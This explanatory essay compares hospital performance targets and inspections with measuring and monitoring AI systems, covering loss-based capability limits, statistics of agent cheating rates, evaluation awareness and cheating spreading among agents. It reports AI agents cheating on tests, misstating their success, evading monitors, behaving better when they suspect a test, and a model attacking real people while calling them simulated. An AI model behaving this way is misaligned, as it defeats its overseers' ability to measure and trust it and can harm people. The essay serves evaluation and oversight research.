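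A perplexity limit would also at least register more efficient pretraining, which a limit on training compute misses. Governments based earlier thresholds on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more compute reliably meant a stronger model. Developers have since found other ways to improve models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order would have required companies to report a model.

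### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He supports shared measures, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the finished model's general ability. The figures come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

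| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

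Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. A company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, giving up almost nothing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

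Kaplan's examples all date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, when pretraining contributed unusually little. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, but have improved quickly since GPT-5.3. A limit would therefore restrain OpenAI more now than it would have then. The older comparisons are uncertain because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and had little unseen text to test on.

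Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). A limit could therefore slow progress by about half at most, and probably by less, since companies would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

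Kaplan would add three measures to loss: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the figures.

### Capability limits compared with hospital targets

Kaplan's objections closely match what happened in England. Hospitals moved effort towards the appointments that counted towards the target, and a company under a pretraining limit would likewise move effort towards training that the limit doesn't cover. Ambulance staff altered the times of late calls, and a company could deliberately worsen its own loss figure. The altered times left a visible gap in the records, but a slightly worse loss would look like any other result. To detect it, an auditor would need access to the company's internal experiments, where researchers would still want to measure how good the model really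 was.

England's ambulance trusts gamed their target and still became faster, which also suggests that these objections aren't enough to reject a limit. A limit's value depends on how much it would still restrain companies after they had adapted, and Ivanov's estimate implies that this could be substantial. But faster ambulances help patients even if some trusts don't comply, while a limit on superintelligence could fail completely if one company evaded it, so the limit needs to be much harder to game than a waiting-time target.

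A hospital target also demands more of something that takes effort, while a capability limit restricts something that companies want. The leading companies would stay just below the limit, and the others would catch up. Because the limits loosen when companies demonstrate better safeguards, companies would be most tempted to exaggerate their safeguards, which are harder to measure than perplexity.

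Wales shows what can happen when a target has no consequences and the people in charge can move it. OpenAI's limits are meant to evolve, and so far no one has a duty to enforce them. The companies could still agree on numbers and appoint an outside body to decide when a limit may loosen, so Downes (2026) goes too far in *People must remain in control of the future* by calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The outside body would also have to solve the problem that ambulance trusts had with category A calls, because each company now measures loss on its own text and in its own units, and one company's 0.90 can't be compared with another's. A common set of secret test text would help, with a correction for how each model divides text into tokens.

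Even a perfectly measured capability limit would cover only what a model can do, so a company that stayed below every limit would still need to measure how its models behave. The GPT-4o update that flattered users came from changes made after pretraining, so the model's perplexity would not have revealed the problem. Kaplan's test of whether a model can evade monitors also measures ability, and doesn't show whether the model would try.

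Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. Ambulance trusts disagreed about when a call began, and companies could disagree about when training ends, since they often continue to train a model after they start using it. The rule would need to start the waiting period at an event that an auditor can verify, such as when the company saved the version it intends to use.

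## Whether a dashboard can identify a poor performer

A hospital or company sometimes misses a pass mark because of bad luck rather than poor performance, even if the records are kept honestly and the risk adjustment is fair. It may also score badly because it looks harder for its own failures than others do.

### Luck and small numbers

Suppose the average death rate after an operation is 2%, and a surgeon performs 200 of these operations a year. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the surgeon's observed rate and true rate, is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 200), or about one percentage point. An average surgeon can expect four deaths a year, but will have two or fewer about one year in four and six or more about one year in five.

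How much this matters depends on how much surgeons really differ. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences:

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + sampling variance)

If surgeons' true rates have a standard deviation of half a point, the true variance is 0.25 and the sampling variance is 0.98. The reliability is then about 0.2, which means about four fifths of the variation in that year's scores would be luck. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for comparing individuals, would take about 1,800 operations, or nine years of this surgeon's work.

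Doctors' scores often fall short of that minimum. *The Unreliability of Individual Physician "Report Cards"* (Hofer, Hayward and colleagues, 1999) studied 232 doctors who treated 3,642 patients with diabetes. Differences between doctors explained at most 4% of the variation in measures such as hospital admissions and blood sugar control. For a doctor with a typical number of patients, reliability was never above 0.40. *Physician Cost Profiling* (Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2010) found that 59% of doctors had scores for how expensively they practise with a reliability below 0.7, and estimated that sorting doctors into two tiers would put 22% of them in the wrong one.

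A funnel plot is one of two standard ways statisticians allow for luck. It shows each surgeon as a dot, with the number of operations along the bottom and the death rate up the side. Two curved lines mark the range in which an average surgeon's rate would fall about 95% of the time. The lines are far apart for surgeons with few operations and close together for those with many, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If 100 surgeons were all equally good, about five would fall outside the lines by chance. Many plots therefore add a wider pair of lines, which an average surgeon would fall outside only about once in 500 times.

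The other method, shrinkage, moves each score towards the average, and moves unreliable scores furthest:

adjusted rate = average + reliability × (observed rate − average)

The table applies both methods to a surgeon with an observed death rate of 4%, using the same assumptions as before.

| Operations | Range for an average surgeon | Reliability | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% to 3.9% | 0.20 | 2.4% |
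| 1,000 | 1.1% to 2.9% | 0.56 | 3.1% |
| 5,000 | 1.6% to 2.4% | 0.86 | 3.7% |

These methods protect surgeons from false accusations, but they also make dangerous surgeons harder to find. A surgeon who did 200 operations a year and had a true death rate of 4%, double the average, would cross the upper line in only about 55% of years. Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it also pulls the estimate for a small, dangerous hospital towards the average. When Pennsylvania's report card rates a hospital's mortality as "not significantly different" from expected, the hospital may be average, or it may have had too few patients to reveal a difference.

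### Hospitals that look harder find more

Collecting more data reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't correct for differences in how often hospitals notice the event. Blood clots in the deep veins of the leg are a common complication of surgery and serious injury, and they can kill the patient if they travel to the lungs. Many cause no symptoms, so a hospital finds those only if it scans for them. Bilimoria and colleagues (2013) found that American hospitals that scanned more reported more clots. A hospital could therefore look worse because it checked its patients more closely.

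Studies of critically ill patients show how large this effect can be. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of earlier research, compared groups of patients by how often doctors scanned them. The rate of clots found was 5.5% where doctors scanned only patients who seemed likely to have one, 15.1% with one routine scan a week after admission, and 20.7% with two scans a week. The two higher figures each come from a single group of patients, so other differences may explain part of the gap. But *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study of injured patients scanned weekly, in which doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots found.

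*DVT Surveillance Program in the ICU* describes what happened when one hospital began routine scanning for deep-vein clots. Staff found 18 of these clots in the period before the programme and 78 during it, while the number of lung clots barely changed, from 22 to 21. If patients had become four times as likely to form clots, or the hospital had treated many more patients, lung clots should have risen too, so more thorough detection is the better explanation.

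Some of the additional clots needed treatment under the hospital's rules. The number needing it rose from 9 of the 18 earlier clots to 47 of the 78 later ones. But the review of brain injuries reports that routine scanning consistently finds more leg clots without reducing the number that reach the lungs, so it isn't clear how much patients gain.

Risk adjustment accounts for how ill the patients are, so it can't correct for differences in how closely staff examine them. One remedy is to publish each hospital's scanning rate beside its clot rate. Another is to compare hospitals on events that are hard to miss, such as deaths, though these are rarer and so more affected by luck.

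### Risk scores tested against inspections

One possible solution to both problems is to combine many indicators, since luck and differences in detection would change the total much only if they affected most indicators in the same direction. England's health regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), tried this from 2013 with a tool called Intelligent Monitoring. It replaced a more complicated tool that, according to *Wisdom of patients*, had been heavily criticised for its complexity and the quality of its data. The CQC planned to use the new scores to decide which hospital trusts to inspect.

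The tool scored each trust on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and reports from whistle-blowers. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The overall risk score was the total as a percentage of the worst possible total. For example, a trust with 12 risks and 3 elevated risks on 150 indicators would have 18 points out of 300, or 6%. The CQC then sorted trusts into six bands and put every trust at 7% or above in the highest-risk band.

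Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared these scores with the results of 103 inspections between October 2013 and September 2015. Large teams of specialists visited each trust an average of 77 days after the CQC published its latest score, and rated the trust outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate.

| Risk score | Good or outstanding | Requires improvement or inadequate | Share with a poor rating |
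|---|---|---|---|
| High (bands 1–3) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low (bands 4–6) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

If we treat a high risk score as predicting a poor rating and a low score as predicting a good one, the tool was right for 49 of the 103 inspections, or 47.6%. That figure makes the tool look worse than chance, partly because four fifths of the trusts got poor ratings while the tool called only half of all trusts high-risk. The last column is more informative because it shows that a trust's chance of a poor rating was about the same whether its risk score was high or low.

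The tool did somewhat better at finding the 13 inadequate trusts. Six of them were among the 27 trusts in the highest-risk band, whereas 27 trusts chosen at random would include three or four on average. But this was the most favourable of several cut-offs the researchers tried, and the result was not significant at the usual 5% level. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the tool cannot be used to set priorities. With so few inadequate trusts, the study can't rule out that the scores helped somewhat in choosing where to inspect first. But they could not replace inspection, because an inspector who visited only the highest-risk band would have missed seven of the 13.

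The CQC's tool gave every indicator equal weight, and better weights might have improved it. Allen, Walshe and colleagues tested this in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?* (2019), based on the first inspections of England's acute hospital trusts. They used a statistical model to set the weights for 57 indicators at the 120 trusts with complete data. A model built on the half of the trusts inspected first matched all of those trusts' ratings, but it got 24% of the other half's ratings right, one percentage point better than chance.

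This is overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its data. With 57 weights and only about 60 trusts, a perfect match was almost guaranteed, and some of the weights made higher risk predict better care. Most of the good and outstanding trusts were also inspected in the second half, so the model was tested on a different mix of trusts from the one it was fitted to. The study is strong evidence that nobody could have learned useful weights from the available data, but weaker evidence that the indicators held no information. Sorting the indicator results into risk categories had discarded much of their detail. On the safety indicators, 94% of the scores were "no evidence of risk", although inspectors found large differences between trusts.

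Both studies treat the inspectors' ratings as the truth, but inspectors can be wrong. *Accounting for failure*, a study of health regulation in England, quotes an informant who described hospitals rolling out the red carpet for inspectors and "sending people who are a bit smelly on leave for the day". Inspectors may also notice things that no indicator covers, such as one badly run ward in a trust with good averages. Low agreement could therefore mean that the scores are poor, that the ratings are poor, or that they measure different things. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from their data.

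Surveillance has worked well for the narrower question of where to investigate. A system at Imperial College London has tracked deaths in 122 diagnoses and procedures at English trusts since 2007. It keeps a running total for each, which rises when more patients die than expected and falls when fewer do, and sends an alert when the total passes a limit. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes these alerts as critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which exposed severe failings in emergency care. Each alert covered only deaths in one group of patients, and people then investigated what was wrong.

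AI companies also use automated scores to decide which conversations staff should read. Griffiths and colleagues could identify the 43 poor trusts with low risk scores only because the CQC had committed to inspecting every trust. An AI company's staff likewise need to read some conversations that its software did not flag, to find problems the scores miss.

### What a clean test record proves

The failures that matter most in AI systems may be very rare, so a test may not find any. Suppose a company runs 3,000 independent trials of an agent and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this bound.

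Passing the test offers limited reassurance, because an agent that does a million tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still have a reasonable chance of passing. Showing that its failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which repeated runs of the same scenario are not. Whatever makes an agent behave well in one run, such as clear instructions or the lack of a tempting shortcut, is still there in the next. If each scenario has *m* runs, and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, then

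effective number of trials = total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios with 100 runs each, and *r* is 0.5. The effective number is only 59, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 5%. Running each scenario a million times would raise the effective number only to 60, so the company would learn more from adding new scenarios.

Runs can also influence one another directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check) in experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, many of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One such network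 is therefore much closer to a single observation than to 256. If the first few agents happened to be honest, the whole network might look safe, but another run with the same model might go very differently.

### Which differences between AI models are real

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published figures on how often five models tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The two GPT models differ by 2.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of 4.2 points if the runs are independent, so chance could easily explain the gap. On the same assumption, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is 6.3 points, with a margin of 4, and is probably real.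 Both margins could be wider if many of the runs repeated the same tasks.

The AI security company Gray Swan began publishing a broader comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant of a scenario run five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

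A model's score is its average cheating rate across the 25 scenarios. The third column gives one pattern of behaviour that would produce each score.

| Model | Cheating rate | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | Always cheating in about one scenario |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Always cheating in two scenarios |
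| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Always cheating in about 13 scenarios |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Always cheating in about 16 scenarios |

Faisal gives Opus 5.5 a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's score is just above that range, but it also has a margin of error, so the test doesn't clearly separate the two models. A single scenario could also change the order of the best few models. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may be partly luck, because the best score among 20 models probably involved some luck.

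The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be luck. With 25 scenarios, the standard error of an average is at most about 10 points, which happens when a model always cheats in about half of the scenarios and never in the rest. Even with an error that large, Grok 4.7's true rate would be above about 30%, far outside the range for Opus 5.5. But the 12-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is within the margin of error. A buyer could use the results to sort models into groups, but not to choose between neighbours in the ranking.

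Gray Swan gives every model the same scenarios, so comparing two models scenario by scenario would be more precise than comparing their averages. The company publishes its data for each environment, which allows some of this comparison. The developer's name is a poor guide to how an individual model performs. The seven best models all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than Gemini 4 Neon.

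The confidence intervals account for chance, but not for the choice of these 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to give agents a chance to cheat and did not draw them at random from customers' work, so a rate of 4.1% doesn't mean that an agent will cheat on 4.1% of a company's tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined a sample of 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of them, and of agents evading monitoring in another 2% or so. The study covered different models and used a different definition of misbehaviour, so its figures can't confirm or refute Gray Swan's.

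A different set of scenarios can also change the ranking. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Most of Fable 5.2's cheating happened in two environments. It would have looked almost perfectly honest if the benchmark had left them out, and much worse if it had included more like them. Twenty-five scenarios can reveal a serious problem in a model, but they are too few to rule one out.

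### Why reported incidents can rise when behaviour improves

As with blood clots, the number of AI failures found depends on how hard people look for them. Suppose an AI system causes 200 incidents in one quarter and the company's monitoring catches 30% of them, so the dashboard shows 60. The company then improves both the system and the monitoring. In the next quarter there are 100 incidents and the monitoring catches 90% of them, so the dashboard shows 90. Reported incidents have risen by 50%, although the true number has fallen by half.

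Audits of cheating in a set of cybersecurity tasks called Cybench show how much estimates can vary. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that an earlier audit by NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis's team checked 1,518 attempts individually and found that when models had no special instructions against cheating, 37.1% of successes involved it. The audits covered different models and did not all use the same denominator, so closer checking can't account for the whole difference. But a chart of the three figures would show a steep rise in cheating that may be largely due to changes in method.

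The organisations that produce such figures often give the same warning. AISI says its automated monitor may miss some cheating and treats its counts as lower-bound estimates. NIST describes its figures as detections by its current tool, not as an absolute claim about any model's behaviour. A person who checks the evidence can also miss cheating. When peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

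Public collections of incidents are even harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, which it describes as unverified. The total depends on how many people use agents, how many of them post about problems, and which websites the collectors search. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 incidents from its compilers' own tests of models, so the list will tend to grow as they run more tests.

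A company can partly separate better detection from worse behaviour. If it has kept its old logs, it can rescore them with the new monitoring. It can also plant known failures in the logs and count how many the monitoring catches. Problems that come to light without monitoring, such as wrongly deleted customer data, can serve as a check, as lung clots did in the hospital. If reported incidents triple but these problems don't increase, better detection is the likelier cause.

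The severity of incidents is a less dependable clue. In the hospital that began routine scanning, the share of clots that needed treatment was 50% before the programme and 60% during it, even though one might expect better monitoring to add mostly minor cases and lower the average severity.

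## How behaviour changes when the measured party knows it is watched

An inspection shows how a hospital performs while inspectors are in the building, which may differ from how it performs in an ordinary week. The Joint Commission inspects American hospitals without warning every 18 to 36 months, which let researchers measure the difference.

### Deaths during inspection weeks

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012. They compared about 245,000 patients admitted during an inspection week with 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before or after. The table gives the share who died within 30 days of admission.

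| | Inspection weeks | Surrounding weeks | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 (−0.74 to −0.03) |

Across all hospitals, the adjusted difference is about one fewer death per 830 patients. Healthcare Dive reports that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths a year if they were always as vigilant as during inspections. That estimate assumes that the inspections caused the difference and that staff could keep up the effort.

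Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the fall in deaths could be due to chance. To test this, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real fall was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes. Patient selection is also an unlikely explanation, because hospitals admitted similar numbers and kinds of patients in both periods.

It is less clear what the staff did differently. Inspectors check things such as hand-washing and the handling of medicines, but Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard Medical School's account of the study, reports no change in hospital-acquired infections or pressure ulcers. Complications after surgery fell slightly, but none of the study's secondary outcomes changed significantly. The researchers speculate that staff were generally more alert. Fox News' *When hospital inspectors are in town fewer patients die* reports that many hospitals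 quickly tell staff about an inspection and hold training sessions, so more than alertness may have changed. An outside commentator in The Rheumatologist suggests that staff may also have checked prescriptions more carefully before patients went home. Hospitals that expected a visit soon may have been more careful in the weeks before it, in which case the study underestimates the effect.

Whatever the cause, this differs from falsifying ambulance times because patients really seem to have been safer. But someone who judged teaching hospitals by their inspection weeks would have underestimated their usual death rate by about 6%.

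### Four kinds of provider

How providers respond to measurement also depends on their motives. Bevan and Hood divide them into four kinds:

- "Saints" report their own failures. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad runs of results in its heart and lung transplant programme, and stopped the operations before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre.
- "Honest triers" neither volunteer their failures nor hide them. The Bristol Royal Infirmary did not try to conceal the very high death rate in its children's heart surgery unit.
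- "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but game a target when they have a reason and an opportunity. England set a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, and in many areas patients then couldn't book an appointment further ahead than that.
- "Rational maniacs" don't share the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. The example is Harold Shipman, the family doctor who murdered his patients.

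Targets work well if most providers are saints or honest triers and stay that way, but Bevan and Hood doubt that they will. They borrow Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, to argue that honest providers learn that not gaming puts them at a disadvantage. Suppose ten ambulance services each reach 72% of urgent calls on time, and the target is 75%. Two of them alter their records and report 76%. The other eight report the truth, miss the target and put their chief executives' jobs at risk. By the next year, some of the eight may have started to alter their records too, and others may have new chief executives who know that their predecessors left because they missed the target.

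In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Bevan and Hood believe that the star ratings increased this share, but the figures can't show a trend because the studies covered different services and there was no systematic audit. Their view is plausible, but the English evidence doesn't establish how many honest providers start gaming targets, or how quickly.

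### Shipman and published thresholds

The public inquiry into Shipman's murders recommended statistical monitoring of deaths among family doctors' patients. Applied to past records, the method would have identified him in 1988, ten years before the killing ended. But Bevan and Hood think it would probably have failed if Shipman had known the threshold for an investigation while he was in practice. He apparently could stop killing when he believed people suspected him, so he might have kept deaths below that threshold.

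The old records gave a reliable signal because nobody had been using them to look for murderers. A known threshold might still have saved lives by forcing Shipman to kill less often, a possibility that Bevan and Hood don't discuss. But if the monitoring wrongly flagged one innocent doctor in 500 each year, it would put 60 innocent people out of 30,000 doctors under suspicion of murder annually, and might still miss another Shipman.

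### Withholding part of the rules

Bevan and Hood's main remedy is to explain in advance how the system works, leave providers uncertain about some of the details, and publish the details afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are working or exactly what speed sets them off. A lottery can likewise publish all its rules without anyone knowing the winning numbers in advance.

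Random checks can discourage a clinic from neglecting the indicators it doesn't expect inspectors to check. Suppose a clinic has ten indicators and inspectors have time to check three. If the clinic knows which three, it can neglect the other seven. If the inspectors draw three at random at the end of the year, neglecting any of them is risky. However, the draw makes the score depend more on luck. If a clinic does well on seven of the ten indicators, it has a 29% chance of doing well on all three that the inspectors draw, and an 18% chance of doing well on no more than one. Two equally good clinics could therefore get very different scores. This matters less if inspectors use the result only to decide where to look more closely, and don't attach money to it.

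*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses random checks, secrecy, using several measures, and choosing the measure after the work is done. For example, academics applying for a permanent post will distort their work less if they don't know which measures the committee will use. But they may think the process unfair, and they can't easily work out what the committee values. If the committee chooses its measures afterwards, candidates may suspect that it chose them to suit a favourite.

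Other remedies have similar drawbacks. Several measures are harder to game than one, but a complicated score is also harder for honest staff to understand and act on. Withholding results until the end of the year delays feedback that people could have used to improve, and in some settings the law requires openness.

The in-person visits that Bevan and Hood recommend, where staff can report problems, take up inspectors' time, and the study of inspection weeks shows that hospitals behave differently during such visits. Being inspected should change what staff do more than what they tell inspectors, provided that inspectors speak to them without their managers present.

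### The case for full disclosure

Secrecy can also hide flaws in a measure. Because outside researchers knew how Medicare calculated the readmission rate, they could show that a new claim form produced about half of the apparent fall in readmissions, and could see that the rate left out observation stays. If Medicare had kept the formula secret, its own staff would have had to find these problems, and they might not have wanted to.

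Honest providers also need to see their results in order to respond to them. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* found that after an English hospital received an alert about high mortality, the risk of death fell by an average of 61% within nine months. Some of that fall was probably regression to the mean, since the system sends an alert when deaths are unusually high.

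These arguments support publishing what a measure counts, how officials calculate it and what the results were. They give much less reason to announce which records an auditor will check next month. How much to withhold also depends on what the measure is for. Practices should know everything about a measure meant to help them control their patients' blood pressure, but a measure meant to catch someone who is deliberately hiding harm must be at least partly unpredictable to that person.

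### AI models that suspect a test

AI models often recognise that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI ran an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, on Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI published this work in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the 96% figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

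The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test, or that it can tell tests from real work. If it also suspected a test in 96% of its customers' tasks, that suspicion would do little to make it behave differently in tests than in real use.

Suppose a model cheats in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the evaluators will measure a cheating rate of 2.7%. If it is equally suspicious in ordinary use, the rate there will also be 2.7%. But if it suspects a test in only 10% of customers' tasks, the rate there will be 18.2%. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the evaluators would need to know how often the model suspects a test there and how much suspicion changes its behaviour.

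Anthropic has some evidence on whether suspecting a test affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the system card, the report Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how far, or even in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might be more careful, or might take more risks because it thinks nobody will be hurt.

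An experiment can measure this effect by giving a model the same task with and without a clue that it is being tested. peralice took an artificial task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. An obvious test would therefore have made Fable 5.2's cheating on this task look about five times rarer. peralice calls the work very tentative, and one task can't show how Fable 5.2 behaves in general.

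OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. For example, an agent that meets a restriction might think the test is about persistence and carry on when it should stop.

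Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was for changed their results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line said both that the test was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour. These opposite effects also mean that evaluators can't assume a model's true conduct is worse than its test results.

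### When a model wrongly thinks that people are simulated

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be dangerous when it is mistaken. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with a live internet connection and without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

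In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so a sincere belief that nobody was real doesn't fully explain its behaviour. The team found similar results in models from other companies, and advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

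Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated caused this. If it was awareness, the newer models might be no safer in a situation they believed was real.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real use. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI announced in June 2026. OpenAI samples conversations that people had with its released models and has an unreleased model respond in the same situations. The requests look natural because real users wrote them. Unlike invented scenarios, a random sample also reflects how common each kind of request is.

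Old conversations are an imperfect test of a new model. The users were replying to an older model, so the test becomes less realistic once the new model gives an answer that would have changed what they wrote next. People may also ask a more capable model for things they never asked its predecessor. Testing an agent is harder still, because someone has to recreate the files, websites and other people it would have dealt with.

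OpenAI has also begun to track the gap between safety evaluations and real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This is like comparing inspection weeks with ordinary weeks, and it has the same weakness, since the result depends on how similar the two sets of cases are.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Bevan and Hood's claim that honest providers learn to game is difficult to test on hospitals, but Vaid tested something similar on AI agents in 17 preregistered experiments. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty automated test that correct code would fail. The instructions were not to cheat to pass the test, and to stop and explain if the agent couldn't complete the task properly.

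When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared record showed teammates' code and marked it as accepted if it passed the tests. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
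| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
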